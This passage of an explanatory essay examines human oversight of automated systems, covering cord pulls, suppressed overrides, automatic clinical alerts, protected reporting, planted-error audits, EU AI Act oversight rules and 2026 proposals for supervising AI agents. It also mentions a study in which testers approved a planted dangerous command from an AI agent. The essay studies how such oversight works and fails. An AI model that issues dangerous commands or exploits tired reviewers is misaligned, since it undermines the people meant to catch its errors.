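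The nearest thing to a comparison between plants is how often workers pull the cord to stop the line or call for help. Steve Schifferes's *The triumph of lean production*, a 2007 BBC report, gave figures of 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and two a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. It blamed the difference on generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The Toyota figure is uncertain, since Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing* cites Toyota's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 a day at the Kentucky plant, but either figure is at least a thousand times Ford's.

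Mistrust may not be the whole explanation. Liker told Graban that Ford had worked with former Toyota people and created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. The finance department then announced that it would measure Dearborn against a plant without such leaders, and that the role might disappear unless it proved useful. Liker thinks the arrangement would have worked with more time, but acknowledges that he can't prove it. The two plants differed in many ways, and a high number of pulls doesn't show that workers pulled for the right reasons. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a company can install the cord without getting people to use it.

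Managers can also discourage staff from using their formal authority to override a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could override the system's choice, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Making overrides easier would have changed little in either case, because the pressure not to use them came from management.

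### Help that comes unless somebody cancels it

If people hesitate to call for help, an organisation can arrange for the call to be made without them. Escobar and colleagues tested this in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), a study of 19 hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. A program used patients' electronic records to estimate their risk of deteriorating. When the risk was high enough, it alerted nurses at a remote centre, who reviewed the record and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse. Ward staff did not have to notice the problem or decide whether it justified a call, a decision that hospital staff often delay.

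The hospitals introduced the system one after another between 2016 and 2019. Escobar and colleagues studied hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, comparing 15,487 stays while the system was running to 28,462 from before it started. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

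That is a large benefit, but the researchers did not randomly assign hospitals or patients, so other improvements in care during those years could account for some of it. The remote nurses kept weak alerts from reaching the wards, and the study can't separate their contribution from the program's.

*A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts Sent to a Rapid Response Team* (Kollef and colleagues, 2014) did randomise patients, 571 of them at one American hospital. It found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care or in deaths, although patients whose alerts went to the team left hospital about a day sooner on average. The trial was too small to contradict Escobar's result. About 8% of the patients died, and detecting a 16% reduction from that level would take nearly 7,000 patients in each group.

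*Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (Courtright and colleagues, 2024) tested a default more directly. Palliative care specialists relieve symptoms and help patients decide how much treatment they want. The trial covered 24,065 people aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. At each of the 11 hospitals, doctors initially had to request a consultation, as usual. At a randomly chosen time, the hospital switched to a system that ordered one unless the doctor cancelled it.

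The share of patients who had a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations took place more than a day earlier on average. The 27-point increase happens to match the average default effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated for yes-or-no choices, though here professionals were deciding about other people's care. More than half of the patients still had no consultation, because doctors could cancel the order and someone had to carry it out.

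The default did not shorten hospital stays, the main outcome Courtright and colleagues had chosen in advance. Stays were an estimated 0.5% shorter, with a confidence interval from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer. Slightly more patients went on to hospice care, and more left hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order. A consultation can help someone avoid unwanted treatment without getting them home sooner, so length of stay may be a poor measure of its value. But as with automatic pension enrolment, a large change in what people did produced a much smaller change in the result the default was meant to improve.

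Calling for help automatically also takes up the helpers' time. Courtright's default produced about 270 more consultations for every 1,000 patients. At the chemical plant, the program could ring the shift engineer whenever the thermometers differed by six degrees for ten minutes, unless the operator cancelled the call. Based on the earlier figures, these calls would be worthwhile if at least one such gap in 95 came from a hot spot. But after dozens of needless calls, the engineer might stop hurrying. A remote reviewer like Kaiser's could screen the calls first.

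### Protection for people who report

Fear of punishment can stop people from reporting their own mistakes, which are often the best evidence of a badly designed system. In American aviation, pilots and controllers can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences, therefore can't identify them from their reports. If the FAA discovers an unintentional violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

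A Danish law suggests that air traffic controllers report many more incidents when reporting is confidential and they are protected from punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, Danish controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year before the law and more than 900 in the first year of the new system. More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them, and the protection can't explain the whole increase, because the law also made it an offence not to report.

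Protected reporting works after the event. It can reveal that pilots keep landing from unstable approaches, but it won't make a copilot call for a go-around during one. It could help indirectly if managers used the reports to change the criteria or the training. For supervised automation, the equivalent would be a way for operators to report, without risking their jobs, a recommendation they wrongly accepted. Otherwise, managers will hear only about mistakes that ended in visible harm.

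### Checking the people who check

An external audit described by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the VioGén system's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully they checked the assessments.

Planted errors can help to settle this, and airport security already uses them routinely. *Threat image projection* adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught it. The projections therefore train screeners as well as test them, which makes their scores harder to interpret. If one bag in 100 contains a projected weapon, a screener expects to see weapons fairly often and may look harder than she would if she saw only a real one every few years. Her score measures how well she does while the projections continue, and she may do worse if they stop.

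A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a team's detection rate. If the team catches 14 out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If it catches 140 out of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. The test must also include sound cases, to reveal whether a reviewer is rejecting everything, and it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of planting.

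*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that missing a planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. It also warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge individual performance. A reviewer who expected punishment for each miss would have a reason to reject anything unusual.

Rotating reviewers between tasks might limit fatigue, but this can only help so much, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Johann Laux has proposed that changing who holds an oversight role might also make reviewers less inclined to protect the organisation or the system's supplier. Each handover risks losing information, though, as when nobody told Enbridge's next shift about the evening's leak alarm.

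A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 40% of errors, together they miss 16%, but if both miss the same errors, they still miss 40%. EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from those who judge without seeing each other's answers. Separate review keeps the first judgment from influencing the second. This distinction could explain some of the disappointing evidence on pairs. A second crew member made no detectable difference in Skitka's simulated cockpit, and the students in the smoke-filled room could see one another staying calm.

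### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and many systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

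For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system (the "deployer") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). So there is no evidence yet of what Article 14 does in practice. It usually wouldn't cover a general coding agent, because writing software isn't one of the high-risk uses.

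Article 14 also doesn't specify the default. It requires a way to stop the system, but a provider could apparently comply with either a system that waits for approval before acting or one that acts unless someone stops it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer sets reviewers' caseloads and decides how much training they get. A provider might also print a warning and consider the duty met. They argue that courts should interpret the duty more strictly, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that deployers should share it where they control the causes of the bias.

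In Skitka's experiments, putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no detectable difference, which supports the doubts about warnings. Students in Manzey's research were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis once they had seen the aid fail. A provider could therefore let operators practise on cases where the system is wrong, as well as warning them. The EDPS recommends including such failures in training.

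The duty will also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since the reviewer might have reached the same conclusion without the system. Many cases also have no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as decisions made within seconds of one another. Planted errors would provide better evidence, because the right answer is known in advance.

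Providers may also protect themselves by encouraging reviewers to doubt the system too much. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency, to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study chose their overrides badly, so a rule that produced more overrides without improving them could make decisions worse.

### Who takes the blame

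A person who formally approves a decision is easy to blame for any harm, whether or not she could have prevented it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, so requiring oversight can legitimise a flawed algorithm and shift responsibility from the agency to the person overseeing it. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it.

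EDPS likewise warns against using supervisors as scapegoats. Both a supervisor and her employer can be at fault, as when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was clearly neglecting her job, because she was watching a television programme on her phone. But investigators also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were paying attention, although people predictably get distracted when they sit in a car that drives itself. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

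There is still a good case for keeping duties like those in Article 14. Operators may not press a stop button, but without one, even the most attentive operator may be unable to stop the machine. Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority and support could have helped the Polish advisers, because a manager who forbade all overrides would have put the organisation in breach of the law. But complying with these duties doesn't prove that a system is safe.

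EU law already limits that somewhat. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a score can count as an automated decision when the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even if a person formally makes that choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. They propose that the technical standards now being drafted for the AI Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, which would let the requirements change as evidence accumulates. A more demanding version of Green's proposal would require deployers to plant errors and measure how often people detect them, and inspectors could check compliance.

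### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Several publications from 2026 propose moving some of the responsibility for supervising AI agents from individual users to organisations. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users risk becoming "liability sponges", people who are blamed for failures that other people's decisions helped to cause. They base this on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They want deployers to give overseers enough time, training and authority, ensure access to incident records, and set clear procedures for reporting failures.

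Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose dividing supervision into layers. One person reviews individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. At the chemical plant, the night operator would deal with that night's thermometer gap, while an engineer would review months of gaps and discover that the program was averaging the readings. Fixing the program would do more good than relying on operators to catch the problem each night.

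*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes enforced breaks, rotation, planted errors, and separating roles so that whoever reviews an agent's output doesn't benefit from its approval. Separating roles would be hard with coding agents, whose users approve commands because they want their own work finished. The paper argues that such measures keep working as a reviewer's judgment declines, because they don't depend on her noticing that she is tired. That is an advantage over asking her to think harder about each prompt, but it doesn't show that the measures would prevent enough harm to justify the time they take.

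No trial seems to have tested any of these packages on people supervising AI agents. The closest evidence comes from tests of separate parts, such as the hospital trials of automatic help, and from Anthropic's study, which planted a command to measure detection. Nobody in that study took an enforced break or handed over to a fresh reviewer after missing the command, so it can't show whether either would have helped.
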